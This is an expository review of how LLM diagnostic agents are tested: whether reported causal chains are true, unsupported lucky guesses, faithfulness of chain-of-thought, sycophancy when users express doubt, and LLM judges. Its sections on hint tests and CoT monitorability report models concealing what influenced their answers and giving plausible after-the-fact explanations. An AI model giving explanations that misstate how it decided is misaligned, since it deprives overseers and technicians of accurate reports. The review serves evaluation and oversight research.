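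Users can decide which links to question by looking at where each one came from. They can check the first two links against the pipes. The link from bearing to vibration came from data, so an engineer may want to test it before fitting new parts. Operators have little use for software versions, but engineers can use them to find out whether an update has changed the diagnosis, as a library update did for one of the tracing methods that Hu, Liu and Fu tested.

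Code should fill in the tags, times and values wherever it can. If a language model writes them, software can at least check that each tag exists and that the value matches the sensor history. Someone also has to save the readings, because a plant's database may later replace them with averages. Ghosh and colleagues therefore keep the original queries and their results, so that engineers can rerun an investigation using only what was known at the time.

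## Whether the causal chain an agent reports is true

The pump's diagnosis record would look just as tidy if its causal chain were false. Someone can open the strainer to see whether it is clogged, but no similar inspection would show whether heat caused the vibration. To measure how often agents get the whole chain right, researchers cause a fault themselves, work out how it spread, and compare that sequence with the agent's report.

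*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 500 faults in large applications made up of many small programs called services. On average, the models named at least one service that had caused the fault in 76.0% of cases, but linked it to the symptom by a verified causal chain in only 61.5% of cases. In about one in five of the cases where they found a correct cause, they gave no verified chain. The models named exactly the right set of causes in 20.7% of cases. This last score is harsh because it penalizes an extra cause, which leads to a needless inspection by a technician, as much as a missing one, which may let the fault come back.

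### Working out the true path

Earlier test sets labelled only the root cause, so they could not reveal this gap. The original OpenRCA has 335 failures from telecom, banking and shopping systems. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), its fault reasons come from a fixed list, and it accepts a fault's reported start time if it falls within a set tolerance. An agent can do well on both with a false causal chain or none. Many test sets were also too easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that the service at fault usually also had the most prominent symptom, so an agent could identify it from that symptom without knowing how the fault spread.

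Fang and colleagues break a service deliberately, so they know the cause, and then trace its effects forward to the symptom. Someone who labelled the path by working back from the symptom would face the same problem as the agent and could make the same mistakes.

An engineer could test a reported chain in a simulator built from the pump's equations. The engineer runs the day of the alarm twice with the same noise, once with the strainer clogged and once with it clean. Flow, bearing temperature and vibration differ between the runs, but the hall air doesn't, so the hall air is not on the causal path. To test a single link, the engineer keeps the strainer clogged but sets the flow to its value in the clean run, −0.2. The bearing temperature drops from 4.5 to 0.9, the same as in the clean run, so the clogged strainer heats the bearing only through the flow.

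The noise in a live software system never repeats, so labelling causal paths there takes more judgement. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the paths for 500 faults in a train-booking application from the injection records, readings from before and after each fault, and a map of which services call which. Two reviewers each accepted about 97% of the paths, but reviewers who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, the two reviewers' agreement was a moderate 0.59, where 1 is perfect. The labels are good enough to compare agents, but some individual paths may be wrong.

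Lu and colleagues score a reported chain twice with the F1 measure, once for the services it contains and once for the directed links between them. Here is how four possible reports about the pump would do:

| Reported chain | Root cause | Score for variables | Score for links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strainer → flow → bearing temperature → vibration | Right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strainer → flow → vibration → bearing temperature | Right | 1.00 | 0.33 |
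| Strainer → vibration | Right | 0.67 | 0 |
| Hall air → bearing temperature → vibration | Wrong | 0.57 | 0.40 |

An engineer who followed the second report would fit a vibration damper to keep the bearing cool, and only the link score reveals the error. But the third report, which only leaves out the middle of the chain, gets a link score of zero, while the fourth, which names the wrong cause, gets 0.40. A low link score can therefore mean that the chain is false or just that it leaves out steps.

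With that caveat, agents do worst on the links. Lu and colleagues collected 5,000 runs using nine agent designs and two language models. Even in runs that named the right cause, no combination of design and model averaged more than 0.67 for links, although most of the better ones scored above 0.8 for services. An agent can easily notice a service with odd readings, but to identify a link it must work out which service disturbed which.

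Using a better model improved the agent's identification of causes more than it improved the causal chains. When Lu and colleagues replaced Qwen 3.5 Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same agent, the share of correct causes rose from 79.2% to 90.0%, but the link score in the cases with correct causes rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. (The extra cases that Sonnet solved were probably harder, which would lower its average.) If a plant upgrades its model and more faults are correctly identified, the explanations may not have improved as much.

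### Right answers with too little evidence

An agent can also report a true chain without having checked it. Any model trained on text about pumps can write "low flow, then a hot bearing, then vibration" without opening any readings. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) therefore records which evidence an agent opened and compares it with the path from the fault to the symptom.

Kwok and colleagues test agents on databases in which tables feed one another and finally a dashboard. In one case the dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, with no error message. The cause is an exchange-rate table that supplies the previous day's rates, which pass into the payments table, then the revenue table, then the dashboard. One agent opens the rates and payments tables, traces the connections and names the exchange-rate table. Another reads only the dashboard figure and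 a log, guesses, and names the same table after covering a third of the evidence path. They count a correct answer as unsupported, or a "lucky guess", when the agent has covered less than half of that path.

Seven commercial models found the right cause in 48% of runs on average, but 18% of a typical model's correct answers were unsupported. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the right cause in 68.8% of runs and had enough evidence for it in 58.6%. About 15% of its correct answers were therefore unsupported, which suggests that this problem shrinks only a little as models improve.

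All 75 lucky guesses came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test. In cases where the numbers were wrong but nothing had failed, all 105 correct answers were supported by enough evidence, presumably because there was no text to copy the answer from. In an early trial with renamed database columns, the error message showed which column was at fault. GPT-5 named the right cause every time, but 92% of its runs were lucky guesses.

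Plants have plenty of text that can give an agent the answer before it has looked at any reading, such as a note from last spring that reads "strainer clogged again". A technician can check whether the words the agent uses for the cause already appear in the alarm text or an old work order. If they do, a correct-sounding diagnosis is weaker evidence that the agent investigated this fault. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) calls a similar problem "keyword luck", and its 400 test cases give marks for citing the key evidence as well as for naming the cause.

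Kwok and colleagues' measure can be too strict or too lenient. It accepts only one evidence path per fault, and on 7 of the 64 tasks used for the ranking, an agent that followed a single shortest route could fall below the halfway mark. It also counts a table as covered once the agent has opened it, so it doesn't test whether the agent's reasoning is faithful, meaning whether the table's contents affected the answer. The measure still seems useful. When they trained a smaller model with rewards for covering the evidence, the share of its correct answers that were supported rose from 83.7% to 94.6%, and the share of faults it diagnosed correctly rose from 29.2% to 36.7%.

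### A route on the drawing

A user who doubts a reported chain will probably start by checking whether its links exist. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check proves little. The University of Waterloo team ran 48,000 diagnoses with six open models from 2024 and 2025. Each model received the alerts and either a diagram of the system or tools for exploring it, and had to give three hypotheses, each with a location, a fault type and a path.

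The harder of the two datasets comes from an online shop with 60 components and 15 types of fault. The table compares two models that worked step by step with tools. An answer counts if it appears in the top three.

| Model | Valid path | Right location | Right location and fault type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 73% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) | 8% | 33% | 8.3% |

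Llama 3.3 was much worse than Qwen at finding the fault, but its paths were far more plausible. Qwen's paths were poor partly because it explored the diagram in only about a quarter of its runs and had to guess the connections in the rest.

"Valid" here meant only that the path exists in the diagram. For the pump, a path from the hall air to the bearing to the vibration is valid because warm air can heat a bearing. A path from the lubrication, or from anything else that could affect the alarm, is also valid. Nearly every suspected cause has a valid path, so having one is weak evidence that it caused the alarm.

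Newer models find far more faults than these did, so the low accuracy is out of date, but readers can still be misled in the same way. A technician who compares each arrow in a report with the piping drawing is running the same test as Riddell and colleagues. An arrow that fails the test is wrong, or at least needs explaining, but a chain that passes may still be false. The next step is to check from the readings whether each variable in the chain left its normal range, and whether the variable before it accounts for the size of the deviation.

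### Mistakes a reader can and cannot see

Riddell and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in the models' reasoning into 16 types. They had GPT-5 label 3,073 runs, and two of the researchers checked 30 of the labels. Lu and colleagues made a similar list by hand from 154 failed runs. Some of these mistakes show up in a finished report, and others only in the execution log:

| Mistake | How it could look on the pump | Where a user could see it |
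|---|---|---|
| Wrong time order | The report blames a flow drop that began after the bearing warmed up | In the report, if it gives times |
| Symptom blamed as cause | The report names the bearing because its reading looks worst | In the report, if it shows the readings upstream |
| Invented evidence | The report cites a pressure reading that no sensor took | In the sensor history |
| Missing data read as good news | A flow sensor is stuck, and the report calls the flow steady | In the sensor history, by someone who knows how the sensor normally behaves |
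| Link never tested | The agent assumes that heat caused the vibration | In the log |
| First guess kept too long | The agent settles on the bearing at once and looks only for support | In the log |
| Contrary result ignored | The agent finds the low flow and carries on as before | In the log |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | The agent picks three readings out of forty for no good reason | Only by looking at the rest |

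Readers can't see most of the mistakes that best predicted a wrong diagnosis. Riddell and colleagues found four such mistakes: fixing on one hypothesis, going round in circles, choosing evidence arbitrarily and failing to revise a belief. Each was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. Mistaking a symptom for the cause didn't predict failure, and runs with this mistake were right slightly more often. That is probably an artefact of asking for three hypotheses, since a run could make the mistake in its third hypothesis and still have the right answer in its first. A technician who spots the mistake in the leading hypothesis should still take it seriously.

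Lu and colleagues studied failed runs of one agent design, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen. With Sonnet, the most common mistake was misreading what a signal meant (86% of failures), which could lead the agent to mix up which service made a call and which received it. With Qwen, the most common mistake was claiming a link that the agent had never tested (68% of failures, compared with 54% for Sonnet). The agent wrongly trusted the loudest signal in 42% of the Sonnet failures and 33% of the Qwen failures.

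Frontline staff have an advantage in spotting signals that an agent has misread. High pressure before a strainer and low pressure after it point to a blockage in between, which an experienced technician sees immediately. An agent that mixes up the two sensors may conclude that the fault lies further down the pipe. If the report states which sensor gave which reading, anyone who has cleaned that strainer would notice the error, even though the report would look reasonable to a manager.

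### Evidence found but not used

Strong models diagnosing small systems now seem to miss the true cause more often by considering and dropping it than by never looking in the right place. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* examined the runs in which Qwen 3.7 Plus, using more advanced analysis tools, named the wrong service as the cause. In 84–95% of those runs, depending on the tools, the model had considered the true cause and then dropped it.

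A service counted as "considered" if its name appeared in the model's thoughts or in its requests to a tool. This is a loose definition, since two of the three systems in the study have 12 and 15 services, and a long investigation could easily mention most of them. But the individual runs show the model abandoning good answers. In one, the fault was a delay in the login service of a train-booking system, and a diagnostic tool ranked that service first. Another tool reported a very unusual memory reading in the payment service. The model found nothing wrong with the login service's processor or memory, decided that its slowness was a symptom, and blamed the payment service.

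With that pair of tools, the model abandoned a correct recommendation in 9.3% of runs and corrected a wrong one in 3.8%. It would have done better to accept the tool's first suggestion every time. When it could look up the raw readings instead of a list of unusual ones, it abandoned a correct recommendation in 5.8% of runs and corrected a wrong one in 5.3%. Another tool gathers observations that support a given candidate. When the model used this tool on a wrong candidate, it kept the candidate 83% of the time. A tool that looked for contrary evidence might be more useful.

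When the model wrote its own analysis programs, it located the faulty service in 85.4% of runs, its best result. In 46.2% of all runs, however, it found the right service but named the wrong type of fault. The equivalent error in a plant would be bringing the wrong spare part to the right machine. The model identified none of the disk faults and labelled most of them processor faults, because a busy processor was the most prominent symptom.

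Agents also mishandle evidence outside fault diagnosis. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 failed agent runs on other kinds of task and attributed 72 to mishandled evidence. In 21, the agent ran a check and the output showed the problem, but the agent never fixed it.

Missing evidence still matters, though, and the untested links in the failures that Lu and colleagues studied are gaps in the search. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* also reports that three weaker models never considered the true cause in 41–51% of runs when they had to write their own analysis programs. Larger systems are harder to search. With only basic tools for fetching readings, Qwen 3.7 Plus never considered the true cause in 30.1% of runs on a system of 64 services, compared with at most 2.4% on the two small systems.

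### Simple agents against designed ones

Many developers try to prevent such failures by prescribing how an agent should investigate. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 90 faults from eight public datasets. They compared five published agents that have fixed stages or assigned roles with three simple set-ups that leave the investigation to the model. The first set-up gives the model a package of evidence and prompts it once, the second lets it query the data, and the third is Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, working in a folder of data files.

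| Method | Right cause ranked first |
|---|---|
| Three simple set-ups | 65–77% |
| Five published agents | 16–53% |
| Seven statistical and causal methods | 6–39% |

These figures are averages over mid-priced models. The best single run, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 88.9% and took about four and a half minutes per fault. A faster combination reached 85.6% in 45 seconds, which would be fast enough even for an operator responding to an alarm.

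A fixed procedure can lead an agent to the wrong cause, as one fault in an online shop shows. A configuration error stopped requests from reaching the inventory service, which therefore reported no errors of its own. The shopping-cart service depends on the inventory service and began to fail. Its log lines about refused connections rose from 43 before the fault to 609 during it. All three simple set-ups used those lines and named the inventory service. One published agent followed a procedure with no step for reading logs and blamed the cart. Another followed the chain of calls from the alert, looked only at calls that services were still receiving, and also stopped at the cart.

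A clogged strainer is the same kind of fault. It makes the coolant flow fall, while the bearing and vibration readings rise. Two of the statistical methods in the comparison look only for rising readings, so on the pump they would miss the drop in flow.

I don't think this conflicts with the experience of the two gas power plants, where fixed queries beat an agent with free use of its tools. The power-plant assistant answers predictable questions about how a controller is wired, so a fixed query can be designed to fetch everything relevant. In an open-ended diagnosis, nobody knows in advance which evidence will matter. Bi and colleagues also point out that they measured how much each agent's program prescribed, but did not test whether this caused the lower accuracy. They scored only the named cause, so their results don't show whether the simple set-ups report truer chains.

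Higher reasoning effort helped surprisingly little. It made the agents run more queries and take 1.5 to 4 times as long, for a gain of 2–4 percentage points. A stronger model queried fewer components and gained 14–18 points. Bi and colleagues conclude that the model mostly didn't use the extra queries to change its answer.

With the weaker of two models, the two tool-using set-ups diagnosed about a third of the faults correctly in some but not all of three attempts. With the stronger model, they did so for 7–8% of the faults. If a technician runs an agent again and it gives a different cause, at least one of the answers is wrong, and this check takes little effort. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the cause is right, as with the analysts in the mining-truck system.

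Some of these failures are preventable. Lu and colleagues built a prototype with two safeguards, one to ground the diagnosis in evidence and one to verify it. The prototype raised the share of correct causes in every combination of model and agent they tested, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points.

### What carries over to a physical plant

Nearly all of this evidence comes from software systems. The mistakes in handling evidence probably carry over to industrial plants, because they come from the language model rather than the system it is diagnosing. A model that blames the service with the most conspicuous symptoms would probably also blame the sensor with the most conspicuous readings. The accuracy figures are less likely to carry over, because plants differ from software in ways that mostly make the agent's job harder.

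The software faults in these tests start suddenly, so an agent can compare the minutes before with the minutes after. Bi and colleagues discarded cases in which the earlier period wasn't clean. A strainer that clogs over weeks has no clear starting point, and the order of events also becomes unreliable. For example, if the bearing temperature counts as abnormal beyond 2 and the flow only beyond 4, the temperature crosses its limit when the strainer's deviation reaches about 2.8, and the flow crosses its limit at 5. The bearing appears to go wrong first, although the change in flow is heating it, and an agent that checks the time order will confidently reverse cause and effect.

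Plants also record less than software systems do. Software keeps traces of which service called which, so an agent can often test a causal link directly. For a link such as heat causing vibration, a plant has at most sensor readings of the heat and the vibration, with no record that one caused the other. Bi and colleagues excluded another 56 of the 542 cases they screened because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find any sign of the fault in the data. A maintenance crew still has to diagnose a faulty pump when its data shows no sign of the fault.

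A plant can't break its equipment 500 times to test the causal chains an agent reports, but it can use a simulator. For the lathe, a simulator supplied 100 injected faults, and experts had also drawn a causal graph that could be used to grade a reported chain. That grade would apply only to the simulated machine, which may differ from the real one because of what its designers left out.

Tests of industrial agents mostly do not check whether a reported causal chain is true. *AssetOpsBench* (2025) began with 141 scenarios on four chillers, which produce cold water for cooling, and two air handling units. Agents can draw on 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how the equipment fails, and 4,200 work orders from 11 years. A later paper, *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), gives the benchmark's size as 467 scenarios in six areas.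 It reports that failures cluster in tasks that require counting across documents, combining several sources, or following relationships between equipment that no document spells out. An agent must do the last two to build a causal chain, so these failures suggest that its chains may be wrong, but they don't measure how often.

A typical question is which failure modes of Chiller 6 its temperature sensors can detect. An agent can answer that from a list, without tracing a fault. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that a 2025 contest based on the benchmark scored whether agents called their tools in the right order as well as whether they answered correctly, and marked down correct answers that came from a wrong sequence. But an agent can call every tool in the approved order and still report a false causal chain. Rewarding the approved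 order may even be a mistake, given what happened to the agents whose procedure didn't include reading the logs.

CausalPulse's 44% at Bosch at least came from a real production line, but the labels there did not cover the path from cause to symptom. None of these industrial tests compares a reported chain with a known propagation path.

A repair can partly test a reported causal chain because it is a sudden intervention on a real machine. Suppose a technician cleans the strainer and changes nothing else. If the true chain is reported, the flow should recover at once, and the vibration should then fall as the bearing cools. The vibration would fall first under the false chain, in which vibration heats the bearing. The fault developed too slowly to show this order, but the recovery can reveal it if the plant saves readings often enough and nobody replaces the bearing on the same visit.

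## Whether an agent's stated reasoning shows how it decided

Suppose a technician reports the pump alarm with the message "Vibration high, probably the strainer again." The agent looks up the pressure drop across the strainer, finds it high, and cites it as evidence that the strainer has clogged. The diagnosis is correct, but the agent would have named the strainer whatever the sensor showed, because the technician had suggested it. Its explanation isn't faithful, since the reading it cites made no difference to the diagnosis.

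Nobody can tell this from the one report. An engineer could find out by rerunning the agent on altered copies of the case:

| Message mentions strainer | Pressure drop | Agent that follows the reading | Agent that follows the message | Agent that needs only one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | Strainer | Strainer | Strainer |
| No | High | Strainer | Another cause | Strainer |
| Yes | Normal | Another cause | Strainer | Strainer |

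In the real case (the first row), all three agents give the same answer and could give the same explanation, but they differ when a technician guesses wrong.

Many current models write a long working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the model's internal computation, this raw text, a provider's summary of it, and the explanation that the user sees. Each step away from the computation can leave out uncertainty and revisions, or make the reasoning look tidier than it was. A frontline user normally reads only the explanation, while most tests of faithfulness examine the raw text.

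### Adding a hint

The hint test compares the first two rows of the table. A researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint had an effect, and the researcher checks whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the share of responses that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people, which are the hints most like the technician's message.

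A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the influence in about 87.5% of the raw reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. A technician who sees only the answer would therefore usually miss the influence. These rates depend on the scoring method, and Young reports that three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

An agent may be especially likely to leave a correct hint, such as the technician's remark about the strainer, out of its stated reasoning. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

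Newer models haven't solved the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a second model read Astra's reasoning and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. On the "Patient Opinion" health questions, the hint shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently, much as in the pump example. Yet Astra's final answers here cited the hint more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An upgrade can evidently make a model's reasoning less revealing even when its final answers disclose more.

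The hint test counts only cases where the hint changes the answer. An agent that can reach its diagnosis from either the message or the reading alone names the strainer in both of the first two rows, so the test would discard the case. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint doesn't prove unfaithfulness, because a model computes many things in parallel and any step-by-step account has to compress them. That is reasonable for minor influences, but the account should still include a remark that changed the diagnosis.

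### Changing or cutting the written steps

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes a more direct test. If a model depends on its written steps, changing an important step should change the answer in a predictable way. For the pump, an engineer could edit "the pressure drop is high" to "the pressure drop is normal" in the agent's reasoning and let the agent continue. If the agent still names the strainer, the original sentence probably had little effect on the answer.

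Researchers can also stop the reasoning partway and make the model answer immediately. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity, and used another model to look for the answer in the written reasoning.

On questions that mainly required recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. Much of the text therefore presented a settled answer as if it were still open. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text reader's was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*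 (2026) also finds that steps written after a model has settled on an answer have little effect, but that this depends more on the model family than on question difficulty.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a single step:

importance = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from before it)

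They estimate each probability by letting the model finish 50 times from that point. In one geometry problem, two self-checks were worded almost identically, but one left the probability unchanged while the other uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then added a hint to 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. The share of responses with at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. This drop shows how a hint can settle the answer before the reasoning begins, though the percentages may not carry over to an industrial agent because the model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

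A step can score zero and still be logically necessary. If the model would write "low flow heats the bearing" from almost any starting point, including that sentence doesn't change the probability, even though the diagnosis depends on it. The opposite error is also possible. Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a model may need the extra computation it performs while writing, even if the words don't describe that computation. Cutting the text would then change the answer and make an unfaithful account look faithful.

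### Looking inside the model

Circuit tracing tries to follow the model's computation itself. Researchers identify internal features, which are patterns of activity that roughly correspond to concepts, and map how these features strengthen or weaken one another between prompt and answer. For the pump, the map might show that the technician's message directly influenced the answer "strainer" and that the pressure reading had no effect.

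Researchers used this method to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku had worked backward from a user's suggested answer to an arithmetic problem. The model had to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and the user had suggested 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written working changed to match. However, the researchers had suspected this beforehand, and the map didn't show why the model used the suggestion.

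*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) adds that full circuit tracing takes a lot of computation on long reasoning, which an agent's investigation usually produces. A plant that uses a commercial model through the provider's interface can't do this tracing at all.

Li and colleagues used seven analyses of a model's internals to look for a compact mechanism by which an authority's hint changed its answers, but none isolated one. The computation may be spread across the model, or the methods may have missed it, so they don't conclude that the reasoning was unfaithful. In a separate study of software vulnerabilities, they suppressed an internal signal linked to one reasoning step. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen signals. This suggests that the signal has some effect on the answer,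 but it doesn't show that the whole written account is faithful.

### When the user doubts the answer

A technician can't trace a model's internal circuits but can reply "I think you're wrong." In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) tested a similar challenge. Models judged whether short written arguments about the effect of an intervention were sound, and were then told something like "I suspect you are wrong, rethink", whether or not their judgment was correct.

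| Model | Correct at first | Correct after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% |

The paper's summary of its findings attributes the problem to social pressure, in which the user argues for the flawed claim. But its detailed results show that this pressure had almost no effect on most models, and that simply expressing doubt did far more harm. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, was much steadier than the two Claude models, which are now old.

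The technician can still learn something from the reply. GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its correct answers and corrected 64.9% of its wrong ones, so about 95% of the answers it kept were right, but only about 42% of its changes were corrections. If an agent behaves like this, its sticking to a diagnosis is mild evidence that the diagnosis is right, while a change of mind is mainly a reason to check the readings.

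Chang also describes cases in which a model argues against the user's hint in its reasoning but adopts it in its final answer. A second model can catch this by checking whether the answer follows from the reasoning. But that check won't find a contradiction if an agent's reasoning leads consistently to the technician's guess, as in the pump example.

### Can another model check the reasoning?

Reading raw reasoning takes time, so a plant might want a second AI model to do it. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three models as judges on 450 maths solutions. People had approved every step of these solutions before a language model replaced one middle step in each with a plausible version that did not follow from the step before. The test measures whether the written steps follow from one another, not whether they produced the answer, although Mittal and Arike call it a test of faithfulness.

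When the judges saw the altered step and the steps leading up to it, they rejected it in 83–95% of cases. They also rejected 10–30% of the original, sound steps. They did worse on whole solutions, flagging 88–94% of the altered ones but also 40–55% of the sound ones, and they identified the exact bad step in only 56–68% of cases.

The best judge, o4-mini, flagged 94% of altered solutions and 40% of sound ones. At those rates, if one diagnosis in ten contained a bad step, only about one in five of the judge's warnings would be right, which would make it hard to use. Newer models should do better, but a plant would need to measure the false alarms on its own reports.

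The judges were also too generous about missing steps. Even with 70% of the middle steps gone, they gave an average completeness score of about 3 out of 4. A report that jumps from "the strainer clogged" to "vibration rose" might therefore pass as complete. (The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges, so the size of the overrating is uncertain.)

A model checking another model's analysis can miss errors even when it has a reference answer. To judge analyses of software vulnerabilities, Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury matched human labels on 42% of one model's analyses, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across the analyses from three models, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. Two people with the same material agreed with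 each other considerably more often than the jury agreed with either.

Judges are also poor at identifying which steps mattered. When Du and colleagues asked models to pick out the important steps from the text alone, the best score was about a ninth of the highest possible under their measurements. Special training helped much more when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer than when it ended in a right one. A technician reading a correct diagnosis probably can't pick out the decisive sentence either.

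### How much stated reasoning is worth

One view is that stated reasoning is valuable because a model often can't solve a hard problem without writing out its intermediate results, where a reader can find them. Boppana and colleagues' results on graduate-level science fit this view. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, from several AI laboratories, called the ability to monitor such text a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

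Explanations also help people or software predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

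gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20% of the possible improvement. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's own explanations draw on information about itself that other models lack.

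The opposing view is that a model can reach its answer some other way and then write a convincing explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls it unlikely that these explanations reflect genuine introspection. Mayne and colleagues themselves found that 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

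The two positions can be reconciled. An explanation written after a decision can contain useful information about how an agent will behave, even though it isn't a record of how the agent decided. The argument from necessity is stronger, but it applies only while the task is hard for the model. Davies and Bearman report that the range of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without written reasoning has grown greatly, and that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, although the model's reasoning remains legible.

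A capable agent may immediately recognise a textbook fault such as a clogged strainer, so technicians will probably learn least about how it decided from its written reasoning in the routine cases they see most. The reasoning deserves more weight when the fault is unusual and the readings conflict.

An engineer can test the explanation on a copy of the case. If the agent cites the pressure drop, changing that reading to normal should make it stop identifying the strainer as the cause, or at least become less sure. The engineer should repeat the run several times because answers and explanations can vary between runs on the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* notes.

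### Letting the model describe a diagnosis it didn't make

Engineers can avoid much of the problem by having a fixed algorithm compute the diagnosis and using the language model only to describe it. Young describes an early version of this approach, Faithful CoT by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into a program and ordinary software runs it. The program is a faithful account of how the software got from its inputs to the answer. CausalPulse divides the work similarly, using ProRCA to identify the root cause.

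On the pump, the technician's message would then play no part in calculating how much the strainer contributed to the vibration, but it can still influence which data the algorithm receives. If a language model chooses the data, the word "strainer" may lead it to fetch the pressure drop and skip the lubrication records, so that the algorithm correctly analyses a biased selection. An engineer can apply the hint test to this choice of data by submitting the case with and without the message and comparing the data requests, which is much easier than judging a page of reasoning.

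The causal graph can also be wrong, and an accurate description of the calculation will then repeat the mistake.

Finally, the model can describe a correct result inaccurately, as the assistant in the gas power plants probably did when it called a speed signal a temperature condition. It could also write "caused" where the graph shows only a possible cause, or fail to say that the diagnosis is provisional. A fixed template like the pump's diagnosis record reduces this risk.

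A plant may lose accuracy this way. In the comparison by Bi, Zhang and colleagues, simple language-model agents found the right cause far more often than the statistical and causal methods did. A compromise is to let the agent investigate freely and then have fixed code test the cause it proposes. If the pressure drop were normal, the code would reject the strainer as the cause, however the agent had arrived at it. But the code would test only the causes the agent proposed, so it would miss a lubrication fault if the technician's message had kept the agent from considering one.

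## How an agent's own mistake is traced to the step that caused it

An agent that blames a fault on the wrong part will probably do so again unless someone finds out why. That requires a root-cause analysis of the agent itself, which researchers call failure attribution. It starts from a failed run and uses the execution log to find the step where the run went wrong.

Suppose a technician closed yesterday's work order for the pump's strainer without cleaning it. The next diagnosis goes like this:

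1. The agent reads the vibration alarm.
2. It retrieves the work order, which wrongly says that the technician cleaned the strainer yesterday.
3. It rules out the strainer without checking the pressure drop across it.
4. It blames the bearing.
5. It orders a replacement bearing.
6. The alarm returns after a technician has fitted the new bearing.

### The earliest correction that would have saved the run

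Much later work starts from a definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps change to suit. Call the new run τ(i,t). The decisive errors are those whose correction turns failure into success:

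C(τ) = {(i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0}

If there are several, the one to report is the pair (i, t) in C(τ) with the smallest t.

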